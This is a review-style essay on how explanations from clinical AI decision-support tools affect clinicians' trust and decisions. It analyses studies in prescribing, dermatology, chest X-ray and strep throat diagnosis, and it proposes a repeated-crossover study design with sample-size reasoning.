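Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable recommendation*, watched eight doctors and eight pharmacists from UK oncology departments as they checked prescriptions. Each of them worked through ten cases while thinking aloud. A mock-up of an AI system recommended that they confirm or reject each prescription, and some of its recommendations were wrong. Every recommendation came with an explanation of one of five types:

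- a local explanation, which showed how much each of the patient's details had counted
- a global explanation, which gave the system's general rules for all patients
- a counterfactual
- an example of a similar patient
- a confidence score

Participants often made their decision without properly reading the explanation. Some found it long and didn't want to make the effort. Others felt it repeated what they already knew, interrupted their work or had little to do with clinical practice. P5, a pharmacist, wasn't interested because "I did not feel that could add something new to me". P3 skipped a global explanation and couldn't remember it afterwards.

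Those who did read the explanations sometimes misunderstood them, looked only for information that supported their first opinion, or overestimated how well they understood the system. Some paid less attention as the cases went on because the explanations began to look alike. Others were suspicious of the explanations. P8, a doctor, wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had ever looked at them.

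These errors would affect trust in different ways. Someone who skips an explanation can't have her opinion of the AI changed by its content, although seeing it on the screen may irritate her. Someone who reads only the parts that support her opinion will probably trust the AI more. A misreading could raise or lower trust. In the heart failure example, a doctor might take the −10 for kidney function to mean that the software has rated the patient's kidneys as failing. She knows they are healthy, so she concludes that the software has got the record wrong and trusts it less, even though the chart was correct and she misread it.

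P8's suspicion is harder to classify, because a clinician who doubts an explanation might ignore it and still use the prediction. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that participants generally liked having explanations but were sceptical about their accuracy.

Naiseh and colleagues could not show how often any of this lowered trust, because they did not ask participants to rate their trust and they showed every recommendation with an explanation. They also included an error in their analysis only if it occurred with all five types of explanation. That was a sensible way to find general problems, but we can't tell from it whether people skipped long explanations more often than short ones.

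### What doctors would cut

The same team then asked eight other doctors to sketch explanations they would prefer, in two online sessions of about two hours. Most of their ideas would reduce the amount of reading. P22 thought five or six important factors were enough, and designed a short written summary that opened into a fuller explanation. Six participants combined related factors, for example by replacing several bars about smoking with one. P24 wanted to see only factors with at least 15% influence.

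The parts that doctors would cut to shorten an explanation may include useful reasons for doubt. Suppose the heart failure software left out every bar smaller than 15 points. The doctor would see only the two admissions (+35) and the weight gain (+20). She would not know that the software had lowered its risk estimate because a blood test was missing, and the remaining bars would suggest a risk of 85% instead of 70%. Grouping factors has a similar effect. If the software combined weight gain and kidney function into a single bar for fluid balance, she would see +10 and not know that one large factor had been partly offset by the other.

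Naiseh and colleagues recommend that some effort remain. One of their design principles is friction, a deliberate obstacle such as a request to confirm a decision before it takes effect. They also suggest designers may need to interrupt clinicians to get them to look at an explanation at all. Clinicians who already find the tool slow might dislike these interruptions.

The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* distinguishes explanations that look persuasive from those that help clinicians adjust their trust. It puts saliency maps in the first group and argues that their visual clutter adds to cognitive load. It puts uncertainty maps, which show where a model is unsure, in the second. But uncertainty maps also take effort to read. In the breast ultrasound experiment, clinicians found the most detailed display, which marked areas of high and low confidence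 on the image, significantly harder to understand than a label alone.

### Reluctance among 41 practitioners

The later study, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2022), was better designed to detect a loss of trust. Each of the 41 participants, all practitioners who often used clinical decision support, saw every kind of explanation. According to a summary by King's College London, the conditions were no explanation, local, example-based, counterfactual and global, with both correct and incorrect recommendations. The researchers collected trust ratings and then interviewed the participants.

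As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the results, participants found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than local and global explanations, but did not think the AI was more technically competent when it used them. This is some evidence that reducing the effort needed to understand an explanation does not by itself increase trust.

Participants were also more likely to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, although the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. Yet several said in interviews that they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much mental effort to understand. The explanations seem to have increased their reliance on the tool but reduced their willingness to use it. A clinician may be persuaded by an explanation during an experiment and still not want to read 30 of them in a busy clinic.

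That reluctance is the most direct evidence that effort can put clinicians off. But the evidence comes from interviews, and "several" could be any modest number out of 41. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour. Someone who expects to find explanations tiring at work might skip them, as the doctors and pharmacists in the earlier study did, and keep using the tool.

### Does effort itself lower trust?

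None of these studies shows that effort lowers trust, which would require measuring both and finding that an increase in effort caused a fall in trust. Naiseh and colleagues measured trust in the study of 41 practitioners, but learned about mental effort from the interviews. Gomez and colleagues asked about trust and understanding, but not effort.

Rezaeian and colleagues measured both effort and trust. After each set of ten images, clinicians rated how mentally demanding the task had been and how stressed they felt. The researchers analysed these ratings separately from trust and did not check whether the clinicians who found a display demanding were the ones who trusted it less. Combining the averages from the two papers gives a rough idea of whether effort and trust moved together. The table shows changes from the bare label, with asterisks marking significant ones. All measures except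 time use five-point scales.

| Added to the label | Trust | Ease of understanding | Mental demand | Stress | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.05 | −0.29 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +21% |
| Probabilities and tumour location | +0.06 | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.39* | +3% |
| Probabilities, location and confidence in the location | −0.15 | −0.46* | −0.11 | +0.21 | +55%* |

The results for the fullest display only partly fit the effort mechanism. It took the longest and was the hardest to understand, and trust was lowest, though the drop was not quite significant (p = 0.073). But clinicians rated it slightly less mentally demanding than the bare label. In their discussion, the researchers write that this display increased mental demand, which is true only compared with the display before it. The stress ratings fit even less well, since the most stressful display also had the highest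 trust.

The study included only 28 clinicians and used one question each to measure mental demand and stress, so it could easily have missed a real link. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the ratings.

The strep throat results also make a simple link between understanding and trust unlikely. When providers saw similar photographs, their understanding was clearly lower than with the Centor Score, but their trust was not significantly lower. With feature bars, their trust was significantly lower, but their understanding was not. If a lack of understanding were the main reason for distrust, both should have been lower with the same explanation.

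Other research is mixed. Rezaeian and colleagues cite Choudhury and others, who found that a higher mental workload reduced clinicians' intention to use an AI tool for ordering blood. This finding concerns willingness to use the tool rather than trust in it, and it would apply to explanations only if they add to the workload. Rezaeian and colleagues also cite Wang and others, who found no significant difference in cognitive load between people who saw explanations and people who saw only the AI's output.

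A better test would give people the same information in an easy form and a hard one. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* came fairly close by comparing text with charts, but it measured how well participants understood the explanation rather than how much effort it took.

Even a strong correlation between effort and distrust wouldn't show which came first. In the breast ultrasound experiment, decisions took about 50% longer when the AI gave a low confidence score. Reading "62%" takes no longer than reading "97%", so the extra time can't have come from reading the score. Clinicians may have looked at the image again because the score made them doubt the label, or because the image was hard to interpret. In either case, they would have reported less trust and done more work, but the work wouldn't have caused the distrust.

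## Whether lower trust makes decisions worse

In the heart failure example, the doctor could lose trust in the 70% risk for a good reason, such as the patient having been weighed in a heavy coat, or because she had misread the chart. Both losses of trust would look the same on a rating scale. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know whether the prediction was right and whether the doctor had a better answer of her own.

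### Four cases

| | Explanation lowers trust | Explanation raises trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Cost: the clinician may reject good advice | Benefit: she is more likely to follow good advice |
| AI is wrong | Benefit: she is more likely to catch the error | Cost: she may follow bad advice |

Lower trust changes decisions only if the clinician acts on it. If she doubts the AI but follows its advice anyway, her decision is the same as it would have been.

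Whether lower trust makes decisions worse depends partly on which predictions the clinician stops following. Suppose an AI is right about 80 patients in 100, and a clinician working alone is right about 60. Explanations lead her to reject ten predictions that she would otherwise have followed. If she rejects them more or less at random, the AI was right about eight of the ten and she is right about six, so she makes two more mistakes. But if the explanations are good enough that half of the predictions she rejects are wrong, the AI was right about only five, so she gets one more right.

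The same average fall in trust could improve or worsen a clinician's decisions, depending on whether she loses trust in the AI's incorrect predictions or its correct ones. If the AI is less accurate than she is, even losing trust in all its predictions equally would help.

### Skin diagnosis by physicians and laypeople

The largest recent experiment to separate right predictions from wrong ones, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians on skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

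The laypeople decided whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The physicians had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of conditions such as eczema and Lyme disease, without any patient history. Everyone judged 12 images. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about 10 of the 12 for laypeople and about 9.5 on average for physicians.

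Each participant saw one of four displays. The simplest gave the AI's diagnosis and its confidence score. The others added a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. About half the participants judged each image before they saw the AI's answer, and the rest saw the answer from the start. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after participants saw the AI's answer. It covers only those who judged each image first, because the change couldn't be measured for the rest.

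| Display | Laypeople, all images | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

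Laypeople followed the AI more when it came with a written explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with the simplest display, the explanation raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. Neither difference was significant by itself, but the two together were (p = 0.032).

The extra deference still improved laypeople's decisions on average, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, written explanations would improve accuracy more than the simplest display whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But accuracy is a crude measure of benefit here, because nearly all of the improvement from AI came from fewer false alarms about harmless moles (11.1 points). Accuracy on melanomas barely changed (0.5 points).

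The researchers produced the written explanations by giving GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis from a separate diagnostic model, then asking it for the reasons. GPT-4V had no information about how the diagnostic model had reached its answer, and it wrote reasons for wrong diagnoses as readily as for right ones. When the diagnostic model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which described the mole reasonably well but was a bad reason to call it cancer.

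Text produced this way is closer to advocacy for the AI's answer than to an explanation of it. A reader who finds it unconvincing has learned little about the model, so even a justified objection to the text is a poor reason to trust the model less. Laypeople rarely objected anyway. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation, and when the AI was right but they rated the explanation poor, laypeople still gained about 9 points more from text than from similar images and about 11 points more than from heatmaps.

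### Did physicians do best without explanations?

Zewe, in MIT's news report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians performed best when they saw only a prediction. This holds for their first diagnoses, which improved by 25.8 points with the simplest display and 17.7 with written explanations. But the difference was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) also notes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, so each display had only about 19 who had judged the images alone first.

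The ranking also depends on the scoring method. When a correct answer anywhere among the physician's three diagnoses counted, heatmaps ranked first and the simplest display second. Written explanations ranked last on both scores, so there is slightly more reason to suspect a problem with them than with explanations in general.

If written explanations did make decisions worse, it was mostly because physicians didn't follow good advice. When the AI was right, physicians gained 10 points less with written explanations than with the simplest display (p = 0.105). When it was wrong, they did 2.8 points better with the explanations (p = 0.65). We would expect this pattern if the explanations had made physicians more sceptical of every prediction, including the many correct ones.

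Xu and colleagues cannot confirm this, because they did not report whether trust differed between displays. They asked participants whether they could trust the AI, whether it was reliable and whether they were suspicious of it, but used the answers only to adjust their other results. Comparing those answers across the four displays would directly test whether explanations lowered physicians' trust.

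The researchers' main conclusion about physicians, that they resisted the AI's mistakes, is hard to establish from accuracy alone because physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Wrong predictions changed their accuracy by about two points at most, compared with falls of 15 to 21 points among laypeople. But without AI, physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so adopting every wrong diagnosis the AI offered could hardly have lowered their accuracy on those images by more than about 12 points. Replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered it at all.

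The physicians' larger losses came from not following the AI's advice. Their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time when they used the AI, which was itself right about 79% of the time, so they would have more than doubled their accuracy by copying it. The sonographers would also have made better estimates by copying the model.

There is also some doubt about who took part. The researchers recruited partly through online medical networks, and their statistical tables for physicians include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant must have given an impossible age for a qualified doctor. It may have been a misclick, but so few people saw each display that one or two unsuitable participants could affect the results.

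In the study, physicians' confidence in their diagnoses matched their accuracy more closely when they had written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08), a significant difference. A physician who knows when she is probably wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, and a score based only on the first diagnosis would not reflect that benefit. But when the AI was wrong, written explanations left laypeople's confidence less in line with their accuracy.

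### Seeing the AI's answer first

Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and that this effect was particularly strong among physicians who got written explanations. The data point in that direction, but with much less certainty than the quotation suggests.

Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave no correct answers on the images the AI got wrong. Among laypeople, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI went first, but the difference was not significant for any display. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher, or 12.1 after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.15). With the simplest display, there was almost no difference among physicians. The order had no detectable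 effect on final accuracy in either group.

The definition of deference can also misclassify physicians who ignore the AI. Physicians saw an average of about 2.5 images for which the AI was wrong. A physician with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each image correctly would get all of those wrong about three times in four, even if she never looked at the AI, and the researchers would then classify her as deferential.

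This also weakens the comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students (p = 0.037), but students who know less dermatology than physicians would score as more deferential even if they ignored the AI just as often. Deferential participants in both main groups were also worse at diagnosis before they saw the AI. This partly follows from the definition, since people who misdiagnose the difficult images on their own are likely to be classed as deferential.

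People who have already committed to an answer are plausibly harder to sway. Zewe suggests that it might be more effective to make users give a diagnosis first and then use AI to point out other possibilities. This could also make negative responses more common, because the explanation may contradict a view the clinician has already formed. Those responses would protect patients from a poor model but might lead clinicians to discard good advice from an accurate one.

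### Explanations attached to wrong advice

The best test of whether explanations reduce misplaced trust is to give clinicians a model that is wrong for a bad reason and show them the reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this with 457 US hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without heatmaps as explanations.

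| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models misled clinicians who saw the heatmaps almost as badly as those who didn't. The difference was about 2 points in favour of the heatmaps, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may therefore have given some protection, but nothing close to the full 11 points.

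Lower trust would have been useful here, but the explanations seem to have reduced it too little. The display may be part of the reason. A heatmap can show that a model used the ribs or the heart, but it can't show that the patient being over 80 was a factor. A written list of factors would have made that bias much easier to spot.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for invented patients, and scored their choices against those of expert psychopharmacologists. AI recommendations did not significantly improve the choices overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly worse than the ones they made without AI. Because the comparison was with unaided choices, we can't tell how much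 of the harm came from the explanation and how much from the wrong recommendation.

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 healthcare practitioners interpreted chest X-rays with AI advice and either a heatmap, a written explanation or both. Written explanations alone caused them to rely too much on the advice, and adding a heatmap reduced this over-reliance. The result casts doubt on the idea, which the skin study appeared to support, that medical training protects people from persuasive text. It also fits with the breast ultrasound study, where the researchers suspected, on weaker evidence, that clinicians over-relied on predictions with high confidence scores.

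Kayser and colleagues found that explanations were also more useful when their quality matched the correctness of the advice. This is consistent with the worked example at the start of this section, because a convincing explanation helps when the prediction is right but does harm when it is wrong. GPT-4V's explanations in the skin study were unlikely to match in this way, because the researchers asked for a justification whether or not the diagnosis was right.

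Dermatologists have made better decisions with explanations than with predictions alone. In an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, average balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless moles that they diagnosed correctly.

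Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, stayed the same for 22 and got worse for 20. Those 20 are 26% of the sample, close to the 29% in the earlier melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues. Some dermatologists in both studies would have done worse by chance. The overall gain of 2.8 points could come from following more of the model's correct predictions or fewer of its wrong ones. If it came mainly from following more correct ones, the explanations would have helped by increasing reliance, and they might do harm with a less accurate model.

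### Ratings that don't match decisions

Several studies suggest that a fall in a trust rating doesn't reliably lead clinicians to follow the AI less, so it may not be a useful warning. In the heart-attack study by Panigutti and colleagues, explanations increased clinicians' reliance on the AI without a matching rise in their stated trust. Agreement and trust also moved in opposite directions among the strep throat providers and, though not significantly, among the sonographers.

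In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe treatment for simulated patients in four conditions: with no extra information, with other doctors' prescriptions, with an AI's suggested doses, or with those doses and a simple explanation. The AI's suggestions influenced the doctors' prescriptions, but the explanation did not increase that influence.

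The researchers also asked the doctors how useful they found the explanations, but their answers did not correlate with how much the explanations had changed their prescriptions. A doctor who praised an explanation might still have ignored it. With 86 doctors, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.3, but it could have missed a weaker one. Doctors' general attitudes to AI did not correlate with their AI-supported decisions either.

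The doctors may still have been honest. People often can't say what influenced them, and an explanation can be useful without changing a decision. For example, a doctor who had already settled on the AI's dose might be grateful for an explanation that confirmed it, but her prescription would stay the same, so the explanation would have no measured influence.

The laypeople in the skin study are a partial exception. For each extra point on their trust score, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to be deferential, a highly significant link. Those with higher scores were also slightly more accurate, which makes sense because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 images. Among physicians, the link between trust and deference was much weaker (0.5 percentage points) and not significant, though the flawed measure of deference could easily have hidden a real one. The trust questions came after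 the images, so some laypeople may have trusted the AI because they had been following it, rather than followed it because they trusted it.

Trust ratings could still matter outside an experiment, because a hospital clinician who distrusts a tool can leave it closed, while study participants have to look at the AI's answer. A low rating might therefore be a better predictor of whether clinicians use the software at all than of how they respond to a prediction they have seen. In these studies, only the sonographer who reported no longer revealing the model's estimates had that choice.

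### Explanation or validation

People who favour explanations and people who distrust them mostly agree that clinicians' trust in an AI system should match its accuracy, but they disagree about whether explanations can achieve this.

One argument for explanations is that a trial can show that software is right about 80% of patients, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. An explanation sometimes can, as with the heavy coat. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, gives another reason: clinicians need to know whether a model is using the lesion itself or an irrelevant feature of the photograph. On this view, a clinician who loses trust after spotting such a fault is using the explanation properly.

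Ghassemi, who also worked on the skin study, makes the opposing case with Oakden-Rayner and Beam in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust. Medicine already accepts some drugs on that basis. For decades, psychiatrists prescribed lithium because of its results, without a settled account of how it worked.

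Their doubts have technical grounds. The same skin-lesion review warns that saliency maps are often noisy and can change substantially after a tiny alteration to the image, so a clinician who distrusts one may be reacting to noise. The review concludes that nobody should take these maps as proof that a model is clinically reliable.

*Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023), a case study on rectal cancer, argues that superficially convincing explanations can worsen automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. It proposes giving convincing explanations only for safe predictions with low uncertainty. Developers would have to validate the predictions thoroughly to know which ones qualify.

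The experiments so far give more support to validation than to explanation, because the quality of the prediction mattered far more than the way the software explained it. In the chest X-ray study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians without heatmaps were about 14 percentage points more accurate with the standard AI than with the biased one. Adding heatmaps changed their accuracy by only about 2 points with either AI. In the skin study, physicians' first diagnoses improved by about 21 points when they saw the AI's answer, and the largest gap between displays was 8 points.

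Validation has its own weaknesses, as the skin study shows. Xu and colleagues selected images so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time in the experiment. When they tested the underlying model on the four main diseases, its balanced accuracy was only 47.8%, and it was lower for dark skin (43.1%) than for light skin (48.7%). A physician who learned to trust the AI during the experiment would have greatly overestimated how well it would perform in her clinic.

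A single accuracy figure can also hide that a model is less accurate for some patients. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Groh and others in which primary care physicians used two AI tools for skin disease. The gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed with a tool that was 84% accurate and widened with one that was 47% accurate. Useful validation therefore has to include results for different groups of patients, in settings like the one where clinicians will use the software.

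Clinicians also need to know how well the AI has performed. Most of these experiments either did not focus on its past performance or did not show it, so participants had to judge its reliability from a few cases and whatever the explanation suggested. Showing the figures may not be enough, since providers in the strep throat study who saw them trusted the AI no more than the other groups did.

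## How to design a study that can detect a loss of trust

An average can hide losses of trust, and a larger study won't necessarily reveal them. Suppose 100 clinicians rate their trust in a tool from 1 to 7, first with the prediction alone and then with an explanation. Fifty ratings rise by a point, 25 stay the same and 25 fall by a point. The average rises by 0.25 points, which is statistically significant (a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.003), even though a quarter of the clinicians gave a lower rating. Recruiting more clinicians would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

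Counting the trust ratings that fall can overstate the loss of trust, because some ratings fall even when nobody's trust has changed.

### Ratings that fall by chance

A study needs to measure how often clinicians' trust ratings fall when nothing has changed, because some will fall by chance. For example, a clinician with a fixed level of trust might give the matching rating 70% of the time and otherwise pick the number just above or just below, with equal probability. If she rates the same prediction twice, her second rating will be lower than her first about 23% of the time. Among 100 such clinicians, about 23 would appear to have lost trust, so finding 25 falls in 100 would be little evidence of a real loss.

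Drug trials have the same problem. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, discusses a trial with 71 patients, and the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint: The problem with personalized medicine is that statistics are being misinterpreted* (2018) quotes its results. Twenty patients responded to both doses of the drug, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher dose. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense if responding is a fixed trait of the patient. More probably, the same person responds on one occasion and not on another. Senn made a similar point about asthma in *Responder despondency* (2014). If a 15% improvement in breathing counts as a response, a patient at 14% and a patient at 16% could easily swap classifications when measured again.

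Even on a reliable questionnaire, a person's score can change noticeably by chance. In *Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students*, 45 students answered questions about their willingness to use AI twice, two weeks apart. Their scores correlated at 0.91, which the researchers classed as excellent. Judging by the published figures, though, the changes in students' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, compared with about 3.8 for the scores themselves. A student's score would have to drop by more than three points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

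Researchers can measure how often trust ratings fall by chance by having some clinicians see the prediction alone both times. Subtracting that rate from the rate among clinicians who saw an explanation can hide a real loss. Suppose explanations lower trust by a point in 20% of clinicians, raise it by a point in 40% and don't affect the rest. With the same random slips as before, about 26% of ratings would fall, compared with 23% in the prediction-only group. The difference is small because the clinicians whose trust rose record very few chance falls, which offsets most of the real ones.

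The standard deviation of the changes is more informative. In this example it is 0.77 points in the prediction-only group and 1.08 in the group given explanations, so clinicians must have differed in how they reacted to the explanations. *Response heterogeneity* (Norbury and Seymour, 2018) reports a proposal that researchers make this comparison before trying to identify who responds to a treatment. The comparison may show that people respond much alike. In most of the drug and treatment trials in *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, the spread hardly changed with treatment or even shrank.

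### Why one switch is not enough

A wider spread shows that clinicians differ, but not which of them lost trust. To identify them, a study needs to reduce the noise in each clinician's result, and averaging over patients removes most of it. If clinicians rate 24 predictions without explanations and the same 24 with them, fewer than one in 1,000 of those whose trust has not changed would show an average fall of half a point.

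A tired clinician may also rate all 24 predictions lower, and averaging over patients can't correct that. The table assumes that a person's mood shifts a whole session's ratings by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. That figure is invented but seems plausible on a seven-point scale.

| Sessions in each condition | Unchanged clinicians who appear to fall by half a point or more | Clinicians with a real one-point fall whom the study would catch |
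|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 4% | 96% |

If each clinician works only one session with explanations and one without, a drop in trust could be a reaction to the explanations or the result of a bad day. Repeating both conditions helps separate the two, because a bad day is a much less likely cause if trust drops each time explanations appear and recovers each time they disappear. Statisticians call this design a repeated crossover, and Senn argues that only this design can reliably separate one person's response from other variation. *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* likewise states that an experiment that gives each person a treatment once reveals only average effects.

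Norbury and Seymour note that repeated crossovers are rare because they are long, expensive and sometimes unethical. Repeated crossovers also require the effect of a treatment to wear off before the next period, and the effect of an explanation may not. A clinician who learns that the software relies heavily on redness will still know it two weeks later, when she sees a prediction without an explanation. Her trust may stay low in both conditions, and the study would then underestimate how much trust she lost. *Designing Robust N-of-1 Studies for Precision Medicine* (Percha, Baskerville and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation that includes this kind of carry-over, so researchers can try out a design before they recruit anyone.

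### How many clinicians

If one clinician in five shares a reaction, a ten-person study has an 11% chance of missing it (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). With 21 clinicians, the chance falls below 1%. If only 5% of clinicians respond negatively, a ten-person study has a 60% chance of including none of them, and researchers would need 59 clinicians to bring that below 5%.

One or two such people are far too few to estimate how common they are. The table gives 95% confidence intervals by the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula in small samples.

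| Negative responses | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 90 of 300 | 30% | 25% to 35% |

If three of ten clinicians in a study lose trust, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from one in nine to more than half. Studying 100 clinicians narrows that range enough for a hospital to plan around, but increasing the sample from 100 to 300 narrows it by less than half.

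These intervals hold only if researchers classify everyone correctly. Subtracting a background rate adds uncertainty, because that rate is also an estimate. If measured trust falls in 30 of 100 clinicians who see explanations and in 15 of another 100 who don't, the difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 to 26 points. Estimating the difference to within five points either way would take roughly 520 clinicians in each group.

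### A protocol with throat photographs

This design uses the sore throat task. Working software uses a photograph and the patient's symptoms to estimate the chance of strep throat as a percentage. Its explanation is a chart with a bar for each sign. The researchers recruit 300 clinicians who treat sore throats and randomly assign them to three groups of 100. Everyone judges the same 24 patients in four sessions, at least two weeks apart.

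| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts without explanations | Prediction only | Explanation | Explanation | Prediction only |
| Starts with explanations | Explanation | Prediction only | Prediction only | Explanation |
| Never sees explanations | Prediction only | Prediction only | Prediction only | Prediction only |

Each session would last 45 minutes, allowing about 90 seconds per patient plus time for some questionnaires. The four sessions would take 900 hours of clinicians' time in total, making this study more demanding than almost any published so far.

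A clinician sees the same photograph and the same predicted percentage in every session, so differences between patients can't explain a fall in her trust, as they could in the CORONET study. Trust can depend heavily on how sick the patient is. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of 57 clinicians said they would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% for a critically ill one. If the sicker patients happened to be the ones shown with explanations, the explanations would seem to have lowered trust.

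Clinicians who see the same patients in each session will remember some of them. The researchers can shuffle the order and withhold the correct answers until the end, but clinicians may still recognize a distinctive throat. Remembering a patient makes ratings more consistent from session to session, so the background rate might look lower than it would with new patients.

In the gestational-age study, explanations always came last, so practice or boredom could have produced some of the changes. In this design, each clinician who switches between conditions sees explanations in either the second and third of her four sessions or the first and last. If her trust drifts steadily over the four sessions, the drift affects both conditions equally and cancels out. The prediction-only group never sees explanations, so it shows what changes happen anyway, including any that are not steady.

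That group takes up a third of the recruits, who provide no direct evidence about explanations. The other weakness is carry-over. If explanations lower trust by one point and half of that loss persists after they are removed, a clinician who started with explanations would appear to lose only half a point. The researchers can avoid carry-over by comparing the groups in the first session alone, before anyone has switched, though this gives only an average effect. They can also check whether trust recovers in the fourth session among clinicians who started without explanations.

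The software is right about 18 of the 24 patients and wrong about six, according to their laboratory throat cultures. If every prediction were correct, the study couldn't distinguish a clinician who had become sceptical of everything from one who had learned to spot errors. With this mix, the first would reject both right and wrong predictions more often, while the second would reject mainly the wrong ones.

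To include six errors among 24 predictions, the researchers may have to select errors at a higher rate than the software normally makes them. That could make the tool look worse than it is and lower trust in every condition. Six wrong predictions are also too few to judge any one clinician's skill at catching errors, so this comparison works only for groups.

Before the experiment, five other clinicians rate how medically sensible each explanation is. They see the photograph, the symptoms and the chart, but not the culture result. The researchers then choose the 24 patients so that half the explanations seem sensible and half seem odd, among both the right and the wrong predictions.

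This avoids the circular argument in the AICare study, where a reason was considered plausible mainly because the clinician had accepted it. A clinician might also lose trust either because the prediction was wrong or because the reason was odd, and this mixture lets researchers examine each cause while holding the other constant.

In *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar distinguish how plausible an explanation seems from how faithfully it represents the model's reasoning. They argue that researchers should assess faithfulness independently of what users think. In the study proposed here, the developers could alter the redness in a photograph and check whether the software's estimate changes roughly as the chart implies. Without this check, a clinician who objects to an odd chart might be reacting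 to a faulty explanation of a sensible model.

The balanced mixture is artificial. If explanations are useful, odd reasons should be more common when the prediction is wrong, and clinicians benefit from learning that. In this experiment, they would learn that odd reasons are unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. The researchers could repeat part of the study with the natural mixture, but this would require more sessions.

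### Four measures for each patient

Clinicians first estimate the chance of strep throat, then see the software's estimate and give a final one. This lets the researchers calculate the weight of advice with the signed formula. A final estimate counts as accurate if it falls on the correct side of 50%. Clinicians who commit to an answer first may resist the software more than they would in practice, so the order effect in the skin study, though uncertain, is a reason for caution.

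After each patient, clinicians rate their trust in the AI's prediction from 1 to 7. Reliance can't replace this rating. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, a validation study, reported a correlation of 0.35 between trust and reliance among 146 people who had initially disagreed with the AI and so could move towards its advice. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in reliance.

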